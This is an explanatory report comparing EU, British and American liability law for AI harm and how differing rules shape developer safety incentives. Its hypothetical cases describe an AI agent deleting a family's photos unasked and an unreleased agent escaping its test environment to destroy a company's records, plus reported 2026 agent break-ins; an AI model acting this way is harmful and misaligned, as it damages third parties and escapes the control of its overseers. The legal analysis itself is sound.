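# Whether differing national liability rules push AI developers towards safer or riskier behaviour

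## Liability and the ways a developer can respond to differing rules

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Countries differ on when the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system owes that duty, how easily an injured person can prove a claim, and how much a court will award. A developer that sells one system in many countries is subject to each country's rules, and how it responds to one country's rules can change how safe the system is for people in another.

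Suppose a company sells the same chatbot in Paris, London and Houston. In each city, a user with epilepsy asks how to come off their medication. The chatbot proposes a schedule that cuts the dose too quickly, and the user has a seizure and a bad fall. The legal claims differ even though the software, advice and injury are the same. One user may have to prove that the developer was careless, while another may need to show only that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The sums at stake can also differ.

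The example resembles a real claim. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which their daughter stopped taking the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, her dose was cut from 400 milligrams a day to zero, and that no court has yet tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

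### The legal terms

Claims like these mostly belong to tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue whoever caused it. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant (the person or company they sue) took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applied mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

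For the chatbot, a court applying negligence might ask whether the developer tested its medical answers and acted on the results. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards, as strong evidence of carelessness. Courts tend to keep the inquiry narrow, though. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects that in AI cases, courts will likewise check for well-established safety techniques but not ask whether anyone should have built that kind of system yet.

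Product liability rules make manufacturers and some sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. The test for whether a product is defective differs by country. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and treats a product as defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

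Product liability is only partly strict. Wagner (2022) pointed out in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* that under the draft EU directive, a manufacturer would still pay only for harm caused by a defect. Wagner sees little difference between a defect and a lack of care when the fault lies in the design or the instructions. US product liability mixes stricter and more negligence-like standards, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the mix varies considerably from state to state. They also found little case law on whether software counts as a product.

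So the name of a rule is a poor guide to how strict it is in practice. A better measure is expected liability, the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount, as the developer estimates them in advance. If a developer has a one in ten chance of paying $2 million in one country for an injury like the one above, its expected liability there is $200,000. In a second country, where the claim is much harder to prove but the award would be larger, a one in a hundred chance of paying $50 million makes its expected liability $500,000. The second country is therefore stricter for this developer, even if the first applies strict liability and the second only negligence.

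### Payment after harm and duties before it

Regulation imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, and a public authority enforces them. A regulator could fine the chatbot's developer for skipping a mandatory safety test even if no user was harmed, whereas liability requires an injury and someone willing to sue over it.

Liability claims and regulatory enforcement can both end up in court, so they are easy to confuse. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints against OpenAI by state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. An attorney general who sues over illegal conduct is a public authority enforcing duties, which is closer to regulation, while a bereaved family asking for damages is making a liability claim.

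Liability and regulation have different weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which is preferable: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know their own systems better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But a person who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI played a part, and a company cannot pay damages beyond what it has. For reasons like these, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and they want liability as a supplement. Weil would rely mainly on liability because it needs no prior agreement about how dangerous AI is. On this view, what developers pay will depend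 on whether the danger turns out to be real.

For a company selling across borders, the more important difference is that a developer must comply with a safety regulation, break the law or leave the market, whereas strict liability mostly makes it pay for harm. The developer may lawfully sell the same chatbot in Paris as in Houston and treat the extra claims as a cost of business. Weil concludes that because strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary from one US state to another, a developer has the same incentive everywhere to make the system safe enough to justify the exposure. That holds among places that all have strict liability and award similar sums. The same injury still costs the developer more in a strict market than in a lenient one, so it still has a reason to treat the two differently.

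### How liability can change safety

The obvious way for a developer to respond to liability is to take more care, by testing more before release, improving filters on dangerous answers and fixing problems faster. However, more liability does not always lead to more care. A company worried about negligence claims may avoid investigating or writing down the risks of its own model, because the record could later help a plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues list this among the perverse effects that legislation might have to correct.

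Liability can also change how widely a product is used. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the standard example of driving. Under negligence, a motorist who drives carefully owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so may take trips of little value without considering the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability, every additional mile carries some chance of having to pay damages. Taxi fares rise to cover the cost of accidents, so people take fewer rides. A chatbot developer under strict liability might likewise charge more, postpone a release, or offer medication advice only to doctors. These steps would reduce the number of risky conversations without making each conversation safer.

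Finally, some firms will find the exposure to liability too great and stop developing AI, but the most dangerous ones won't necessarily stop first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder wins an auction and overpays. The companies most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underrate its risks. A judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets or too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause, also has less to fear from a large award than a rich competitor. A strict rule could therefore drive out some careful firms and leave more of the market to less careful ones.

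### The four responses

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a company's response to strict EU rules into two decisions, which firms in practice make together. The company decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too or keep a second version for other countries. This framework also fits liability, though under liability rules a firm can also stay and pay damages. The framework gives three responses, and a fourth concerns where the developer does its work rather than where it sells.

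**Uniform practice** means applying one safety standard in every country. If the developer adopts the strict market's standard, users in Houston get the protection that the rules in Paris require, and safety rises in both places. The spread of EU standards beyond the EU is called the Brussels effect, and it happens either because firms choose to apply those standards elsewhere, as here, or because foreign laws copy them. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* (2013) quotes Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the effect, describing it as "unilateral regulatory globalization". A developer with most of its customers in lenient markets may instead apply a middling standard everywhere and pay the resulting claims in the strict market. Users in lenient markets still gain some protection this way, but those in the strict market get less than their own rules might have led them to expect.

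A developer can instead sell **country-specific versions** of a product, with different safety measures or features. The Paris chatbot declines to plan a withdrawal from epilepsy medication and refers the user to a doctor, while the Houston one still answers. Safety improves in the strict market and stays about the same in the lenient one, so the overall gain is smaller than if the developer had made the same change everywhere. Work on the Paris version may also make the Houston one safer or less safe. Tests for Paris may expose a fault that the company then fixes for everyone, or the work may take engineers away from the Houston version.

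**Withdrawal from the strict market** ends both the injuries this chatbot would have caused there and the benefits it provided. The effect on safety depends on what people use instead. Some will go without or ask a doctor, while others will switch to a rival product, possibly from a firm less worried about lawsuits. Safety does not improve in the lenient market, and the developer loses whatever reason for caution its strict-market sales gave it.

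The last response is **relocation of risky work**, such as moving early trials of a new model to a country where claims are rare. This is the clearest case of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a risky activity falls under weaker rules. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) uses the term more broadly, for any way of structuring activity around gaps or differences in the law, including tax shelters. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold apply it to AI companies that shift operations to a more permissive country.

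When a developer relocates, people who live near the new site or take part in its trials face more risk. The country with stricter rules avoids those local risks, but software developed abroad can still cause harm there. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to create a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. If the laboratory had moved abroad to avoid French law, the distance would not have protected computer owners in Paris. Overall safety falls if the developer drops precautions when it moves, but hardly changes if it keeps them.

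How much a developer gains by moving its work to a country with laxer liability rules depends largely on whether the stricter law would still apply. Courts decide this under choice-of-law rules, which determine which country's law governs a cross-border claim. A developer that expects to pay victims in Paris the damages set by French law has less to gain from moving elsewhere. Claimants already sue abroad. A Canadian mother, for example, has sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

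A large company can mix these responses. It might train every model to one standard, vary the finished product by country, and withhold one feature from the strictest market. Lancieri and colleagues also allow for evasion, where a company stays in a market and ignores its rules. The nearest equivalent under liability is to keep selling while arranging the company's affairs so that victims cannot collect damages.

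### Why the answer can differ from country to country

In an invented example, the chatbot has 30 million users in a strict market and 90 million in a lenient one. Before the strict market tightened its rules, the chatbot injured 10 people a year per million users in both markets. The safer design reduces that rate to 4.

| Response | Injuries, strict market | Injuries, lenient market | Total | Per million users |
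|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 10 |
| Uniform practice, strict standard | 120 | 360 | 480 | 4 |
| Uniform practice, middling standard (7 per million) | 210 | 630 | 840 | 7 |
| Country-specific versions | 120 | 900 | 1,020 | 8.5 |
| Withdrawal, users go without | 0 | 900 | 900 | 10 |
| Withdrawal, users switch to a worse product (12 per million) | 360 | 900 | 1,260 | 10.5 |

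A health minister in the strict market would prefer country-specific versions to an intermediate uniform standard, because they mean 120 injuries at home instead of 210. A health minister in the lenient market would prefer the uniform standard, as would anyone trying to minimise total injuries across both markets. Withdrawing from the strict market leads to fewer total injuries than country-specific versions if users there go without the product, but to a higher injury rate per user, because all the remaining users have the less safe version. If users in the strict market switch to something worse, the stricter rule raises injuries in the country that adopted it.

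The table has no row for relocation because its risks don't grow with the number of users. A rare accident during development could outweigh everything in the table, and the people it harmed might never have used the chatbot. Weil stresses the position of such third parties, who, unlike dissatisfied customers, can't respond by taking their business to a competitor.

Whether differing rules make AI safer also depends on what they are compared with. Country-specific versions result in 1,020 injuries, which is fewer than the 1,200 when both markets are lenient, but 540 more than when both are strict and the developer uses the safer design throughout. Two people who disagree about whether differing rules make AI safer or riskier may therefore both be right about the same developer, if one is considering the effect of a country tightening its law and the other the effect of the remaining countries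 not doing so.

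## How EU, British and American law treat harm caused by AI

Expected liability for harm caused by AI is often higher in the United States than in the European Union, though this varies with the kind of harm. The EU is usually seen as strict and the United States as lenient, with Britain somewhere in between. The EU has a new strict-liability law that covers software, while American plaintiffs mostly rely on older state law.

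### The European Union

Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, settles the question. According to the preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. This applies even if the product is free, because the EU's definition of supply includes anything a business gives away in the course of its trade.

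The 1985 directive still governs products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, so a chatbot launched in 2025 starts out under the old law, but a later change can bring it under the new one. DataGuidance explains that if an update, or the system's own continued learning, substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified version as newly supplied at that moment. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes it more dangerous. Developers and claimants will probably argue over which model upgrades meet that test.

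A second dispute concerns text, which is most of what chatbots produce. The preamble excludes information, such as media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a bad medication schedule is also just information. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that generated the schedule. That seems the better reading, since the directive expressly covers AI systems and many of them do little except produce information, but no court has had the chance to rule on it under the new text.

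**The defect test** is the public's entitlement to safety, and Article 7 lists what a court must weigh in applying it. Several items could matter for AI:

- reasonably foreseeable use, which can include uses the developer advises against
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after release
- safety requirements, including cybersecurity
- the specific needs of the users for whom the product is meant

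The court assesses the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its software still has control, so it remains responsible for changes it makes after the sale. But a product does not become defective merely because somebody later sells a better one.

The directive helps claimants most with evidence. According to the preamble published by the Council of the EU (2024), injured people had struggled to gather proof under the old rules. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claimant has made a plausible case, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.

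Under Article 10, the court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If a product's complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. According to DataGuidance, a person suing over an AI system can show this difficulty without explaining how the system works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

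To escape liability under Article 11, a company must prove that it never put the product on the market or into service, that complying with the law caused the defect, or that the defect probably arose after release. The last defence is of little use to AI developers because it does not cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control.

The development-risk defence could matter more. A company is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The defence might cover a model that behaved in a way nobody had observed before, but it almost certainly would not cover invented facts, because it is well known that language models produce them. In 2001 an English judge, applying the old directive's wording, rejected a similar argument about blood infected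 with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags did, and the judge held that the defence fails once the general risk is known.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product, property used only for work, and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer that has paid for someone's treatment can take over that person's claim. The directive abolishes the rule that deducted the first €500 of property damage. No contract term, including one in the terms of use, can exclude or limit what the injured person may recover.

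The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts an open-source model online is therefore exempt, but a company that builds a paid product on that model can be liable for the model's defects, because manufacturers are responsible for defective components. It is less clear whether the exemption covers companies that give models away for business reasons. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, and suspects that the commercial setting matters more than the lack of a price. By the same reasoning, an AI company that releases free model weights to win customers would be exposed to claims.

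### One directive in 27 versions

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many member states have been late. Four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). According to Januschewsky, Germany passed its act on 8 October and officially published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

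The delay matters because, under settled EU law, a private person can't rely on an unimplemented directive against a company. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the injured person may be able to sue the state for failing to implement it. In a country that misses the deadline, a family with a good claim under the directive may spend its first year in court arguing about which law applies.

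Even the countries that are on time differ from one another. The directive lets member states make the rules stricter or looser only where it gives them a choice, but some of those choices are important. Covington, another law firm, reported in June 2026 that Finland's draft had no development-risk defence, whereas Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others had kept it. A developer whose product failed in an unforeseeable way would therefore have to pay damages in Finland but might not in Germany. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had also softened the wording on how much difficulty in proving their case claimants must show, and it doubts whether the directive permits that. Denmark's draft would allow courts to make a defendant compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not and would rule out fines for refusing.

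The amount of compensation also varies, because the directive requires payment for material losses but leaves pain, suffering and grief to national law. This may be the largest difference for psychological injuries, where the medical bills are often small compared with the suffering.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's version of the 1985 directive, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, remained in force after the country left the EU. The Act imposes strict liability for products whose safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect", and includes a development-risk defence. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which plainly covers a car, toy or medical device with AI inside it but may not cover a chatbot that users reach through a website.

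The courts have not resolved this. English judges have traditionally treated software on a disc as goods but have been reluctant to treat downloaded software the same way. In a 2018 case about sales agents, the Court of Appeal held that software supplied electronically was not goods. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2021 in the same dispute, though it was interpreting different legislation. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing the Act since 2025.

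If the Act doesn't apply, the claimant must rely on negligence or on a contract with the developer. In negligence, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and was careless, and there is no general presumption in the claimant's favour when the technology is complex. English courts order each side to disclose documents that damage its own case, which is more than courts in many continental countries have traditionally required. The claimant still needs an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done.

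The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its January 2026 consultation draft on harm caused by AI started from the position that an AI system has no legal personality, so liability must rest with a person or a company under the ordinary rules. A business therefore doesn't answer for its software as it does for an employee, because vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their staff's wrongs, requires a wrongdoer who is a legal person. The taskforce published its final statement in July. Its statements do not bind any court, although judges have relied on an earlier one about cryptoassets.

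Northern Ireland is an exception because its post-Brexit arrangements require it to implement the new EU directive by the same date as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A chatbot would then clearly be a product in Northern Ireland, while its status in Great Britain would remain doubtful. Few developers are likely to redesign anything for a market of about two million people, but a company could face two different liability rules within the UK.

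### The United States

American liability law is mostly state law. A person injured by a chatbot will usually plead both negligence and product liability. In a design-defect claim, many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Others use a test of whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and California allows either test. For a chatbot, the alternative design might be an age check, a time limit, or a rule that ends a conversation about self-harm and gives a crisis number.

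In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other judges.

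In 2023 two judges in California ruled differently on similar allegations that social media platforms had harmed children by design. The state judge rejected the product liability claims but let the negligence claims proceed. The federal judge assessed the platforms feature by feature and accepted some features as products. The state litigation produced its first verdict in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The verdict offers some encouragement to plaintiffs suing AI developers, because she won without having to show that the platforms were products.

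Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of material that others provide. Websites have used it to defeat many claims over users' posts. It fits generative AI badly because the developer's own system writes the words. Character Technologies did not rely on it when asking the Florida court to dismiss the case. A developer might still invoke it where a chatbot merely repeats a web page. No higher court has settled whether Section 230 covers AI output.

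Much of what makes the United States expensive for defendants lies outside the liability rules themselves:

- **Discovery.** Before trial each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. Internal messages about a known risk can be worth more to a plaintiff than any presumption.
- **Contingency fees.** The lawyer takes a share of the award, commonly about a third, and nothing if the case fails. Each side normally bears its own legal costs whoever wins, so a family without savings can sue a large company.
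- **Juries.** Ordinary citizens usually decide both liability and the amount. English injury cases go before a judge, as do those in most of the EU.
- **Punitive damages.** A jury can add a sum meant to punish. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, of which $200 million was punitive. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

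English law allows punitive damages in only a few narrow situations, including when a defendant calculated that the profit would exceed the compensation owed. The EU directive provides only for compensation.

### How jurors divide the blame

American juries often have to divide fault in percentages between several parties, and state rules then convert those percentages into money. In a handful of states, an injured person who is even one per cent at fault gets nothing. A larger number of states deny payment at 50 or 51 per cent. Similar thresholds decide whether a rich defendant must also cover a poorer one's share. If jurors adjusted their findings to avoid these thresholds, a developer could learn little from the written rules about what it would pay.

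Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 US participants recruited online. Each person judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. In the first phase, they divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and they divided it again among the other three. In the last phase, a randomly chosen two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a cliff, and the rest learned only rules without one. Everyone then divided the fault once more, while a calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

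About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. When participants could no longer choose the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since scaling up everyone else's share to fill the gap also raises the victim's. After allowing for that, the victim or user still took on extra blame in 26 of 95 responses, or 27 per cent.

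The cliffs made much less difference. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. With all four pooled, learning about a cliff raised the chance of a final verdict on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 responses in the groups told about a cliff moved across it, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Participants who crossed and explained why tended to offer a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to be paid, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

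Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of AI each liable for the whole loss without jurors inventing fault to exploit the rule. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each cliff rule had only about 65 responses, and for one of them the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 15 points. The participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together after hearing from lawyers and, often, a grieving family. The finding about blame is better supported and bears more directly on what developers pay. In the weight-loss case, participants in the second phase put an average of 64 per cent of the fault on the victim, which in most states would leave the victim with no compensation.

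### A teenager's psychological injury

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for several hours a day. The chatbot encourages her to withdraw from her friends, and she develops severe depression that needs hospital treatment.

In the EU she has a good claim if the product falls under the new directive. A doctor has diagnosed her condition, so it counts as damage. Her lawyers would argue that use by teenagers was foreseeable and ask for the company's records of how minors used the app. The developer would contest causation, since depression has many causes, and might argue that her complaint concerns information. The presumptions help her, but she must still show that a causal link is likely. If she wins, compensation for her suffering depends on national law and will be modest in many countries.

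In England she would sue under the Consumer Protection Act and also in negligence, because a court may find that the chatbot isn't a product. English law compensates recognised psychiatric illness but not ordinary distress. Under the 2024 judicial guidelines, damages for pain and suffering from the most severe psychiatric injuries are roughly £67,000 to £141,000, and she could claim separately for therapy and lost earnings.

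In the United States she would plead negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The *Garcia* ruling helps her, discovery would give her access to the company's files, and a jury might be sympathetic. But she could lose on causation, or her state's courts might not treat chatbots as products. Outcomes vary much more than in Europe, and the largest possible recovery is far higher.

### An agent that deletes a family's files

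In this case a parent asks an AI agent to free up space on the home computer. The agent erases 12 years of photographs.

The EU directive covers this case almost exactly. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), a Dutch consumer guide, uses the example of lost photos and notes that compensation includes the cost of recovering them. An AI deleting files that nobody asked it to delete looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. The developer might reply that the instruction was vague or that the parent clicked through a warning, and the directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault. The claim would not cover any business invoices the parent kept on the computer.

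Winning may not bring the family much money. Recovering the photographs might cost a few hundred euros, and if they are gone for good, they have no market price. Whether the family gets anything for the sentimental loss again depends on national law.

A British family is worse off. The 1987 Act covers damage to property, but besides the doubt about software, it is unclear whether a photograph stored as data counts as property. The Court of Appeal held in 2014 that an electronic database is not tangible property that a person can possess. The same uncertainty affects a negligence claim, because courts are reluctant to compensate financial loss without physical damage. The family probably has a better claim in contract or under consumer law, against whoever sold them the agent.

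American courts face a similar problem. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer whose product merely fails, without injuring anybody or damaging other property, must generally rely on the contract, which the developer wrote. Few lawyers working for a share of the award would take a claim worth a few hundred dollars. Jurors might also put much of the blame on the victim. In the data-loss case used by Nguyen and colleagues, participants assigned an average of 41 per cent of the fault to the victim, who managed a shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. In the groups used to study a rule that bars recovery at 50 per cent fault, a third of the responses gave him between 50 and 70 per cent, enough to deny him any payment.

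### An agent that escapes a test

For the third case, suppose that a developer is testing an unreleased agent. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into a logistics company's systems and destroys its booking records, and the company loses a week's business. The case resembles real events in 2026, when AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

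The company has no claim under the EU directive, mainly because only natural persons can recover and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It would have no claim even if the agent had been on sale for years.

The other, less certain obstacle is that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An unreleased agent has not been placed on the market. But a business can put a product into service by using it commercially in the EU before anyone has sold it there, and the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that tests an agent in Paris as part of its business has arguably used it commercially in the EU. A test in San Francisco is harder to describe as use in the EU, although a claimant could argue that the agent was in use there once it began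 operating on a computer in the EU. If the developer was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, the defence might fail.

These points would matter for any private individual harmed in the same incident. If the agent also wiped family photographs that a driver kept on the company's server, the driver could claim for them, provided the agent counted as being on the market or in service.

The logistics company would have to turn to national law, which the directive leaves intact. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and does not exclude purely financial losses. German law is narrower, but its courts have treated the erasure of data from a company's own drives as damage to property. Both require proof of fault. The EU planned a companion directive to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

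Under English law, liability would also depend on fault, and a court would then separate the losses the company can recover from those it cannot. In a well-known 1973 case, contractors negligently cut the power to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal ruined in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on later batches it could not start. By analogy, the logistics company might recover the cost of restoring its records, if a court accepts that destroying them is physical damage, but probably not all of the lost bookings.

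The law is similar in California, where many AI developers are based. In 2019 the state's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a huge gas leak. The federal anti-hacking statute allows private lawsuits, but it is aimed at deliberate break-ins, and a developer that lost control of a test did not intend one. A plaintiff could try claiming strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil has argued that courts should extend this liability to AI, but that is not established law. Negligence is the more realistic claim, and discovery might produce the evidence for it. If the developer's files showed that engineers had known the test environment was not secure and carried on, the plaintiff could also seek punitive damages.

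### Who can expect to pay more

A developer's expected liability depends on both the size and the number of payments, and payments for serious injuries are much larger in the United States. The young woman in Los Angeles won $6 million, while the top of the English range for severe psychiatric injury is about $190,000. A claim in England would therefore need to be more than 30 times as likely to succeed for the developer's expected liability to be the same in both countries. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the English figure excludes treatment and lost earnings, and because a first verdict in a high-profile trial is not an average award. If the other losses doubled the English award, the claim would still need to be about 16 times as likely to succeed. Strict liability and a few presumptions might double or triple a claimant's chances, but they seem unlikely to do more.

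The available figures on how often people sue point the same way, although they predate the new directive. The European Commission's 2018 review of the old directive found at least 798 claims across the EU between 2000 and 2016, or about 50 a year. In recent years, American plaintiffs have filed tens of thousands of product liability cases a year in the federal courts alone, most of them in mass litigation over a few products. The European count is incomplete because many claims settle without leaving a record. Even so, a gap this large must have causes beyond the wording of the liability rules. Public healthcare is probably one of them, since an injured European has fewer medical bills to recover.

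The directive may narrow the difference. Covington expects more claims, and disclosure will give European claimants something closer to American discovery. Reed Smith warns companies that in many member states advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged, so a claimant may be able to obtain it. Insurers can also pursue the claims they take over, and they have the money and patience that injured people often lack.

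The EU is already stricter than the United States about small losses suffered by many people. If a faulty update made an agent delete the photographs of 100,000 families, each family could claim €300. If only 2% sued, the developer would pay €600,000. The directive also lets a representative bring claims on behalf of many people, and a successful claim for all the families would cost the developer €30 million. In the United States, the economic loss rule and the developer's terms of use could bring the total close to zero.

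The United States is therefore the stricter market for a teenager's depression, and the EU is stricter for damage to a family's photographs. Neither is clearly stricter for the hacked company, because the outcome depends on proving fault and on how a court classifies the loss. A developer that worries mainly about very large awards will pay most attention to American juries, even if its lawyers spend more time on the European directive.

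## Which country's rules can reach a developer

A strict law raises a developer's expected liability only if injured people can use it against that developer and then collect what a court awards. Suppose a woman with epilepsy in Seville follows a chatbot's advice on stopping her medication in 2027, has a seizure and breaks her hip. The company that runs the chatbot has its headquarters and all its engineers in San Francisco. To be compensated, she needs a court that will hear her case, a law that favours her, a defendant she can sue, and a way to collect any damages.

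### A court in Seville

The Brussels I bis regulation sets shared rules for EU countries on which court hears a civil case. Fossati explains in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* that these rules generally apply only to defendants established in a member state, so Spain's own rules decide whether its courts can hear a claim against a Californian company. Spanish courts can hear the claim if the harm happened in Spain. As an exception, the EU regulation lets consumers sue at home over a contract with a business that directs its activities to their country, wherever the business is based. A chatbot with a Spanish-language site and prices in euros would probably meet that test.

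Several large American developers contract with European users through an Irish subsidiary, and the shared rules then apply in full. The woman could sue the subsidiary in Ireland or in the place where the damage occurred. Fossati worries that this place is hard to identify when software is supplied over the internet, because the user's location may be impossible to trace. This is a much smaller problem for an injury such as a broken hip than for lost money or data.

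A claimant who sues in Seville may still be able to use American discovery. A US statute allows federal judges to order a company in their district to hand over documents for use in a foreign lawsuit. The judge can refuse, and may do so if the Spanish court could get the documents itself.

### Which law the court applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law governs most claims for harm not based on a contract. Under Article 4, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the company acted. If both sides habitually reside in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can depart from either rule when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

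Article 5 has a separate rule for products. The court considers, in order, the country where the injured person lives, where they acquired the product, and where the damage occurred, and applies the law of the first one in which the product was marketed. But if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that this product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in that country, the law of the company's home country applies.

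A chatbot developer would find that exception hard to use. According to Fossati, scholars take "marketed" to mean offered to the public, even without advertising aimed at the country, and software that anyone can download is arguably on the market everywhere. A developer that blocked Spanish users would have a better argument, especially if the woman had bypassed the block by disguising her location.

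It is also unclear how Article 5 treats country-specific versions of a product. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) notes a dispute over whether "product" means only the item that caused the harm or also others of the same type. If a company markets similar chatbots in Spain and the United States, and the American version injures a Spanish resident on holiday in Houston, Spanish law could apply under the wider reading. The Commission found that member states had little experience of choice-of-law problems in AI cases, and concluded that it was probably too early to write special rules for them.

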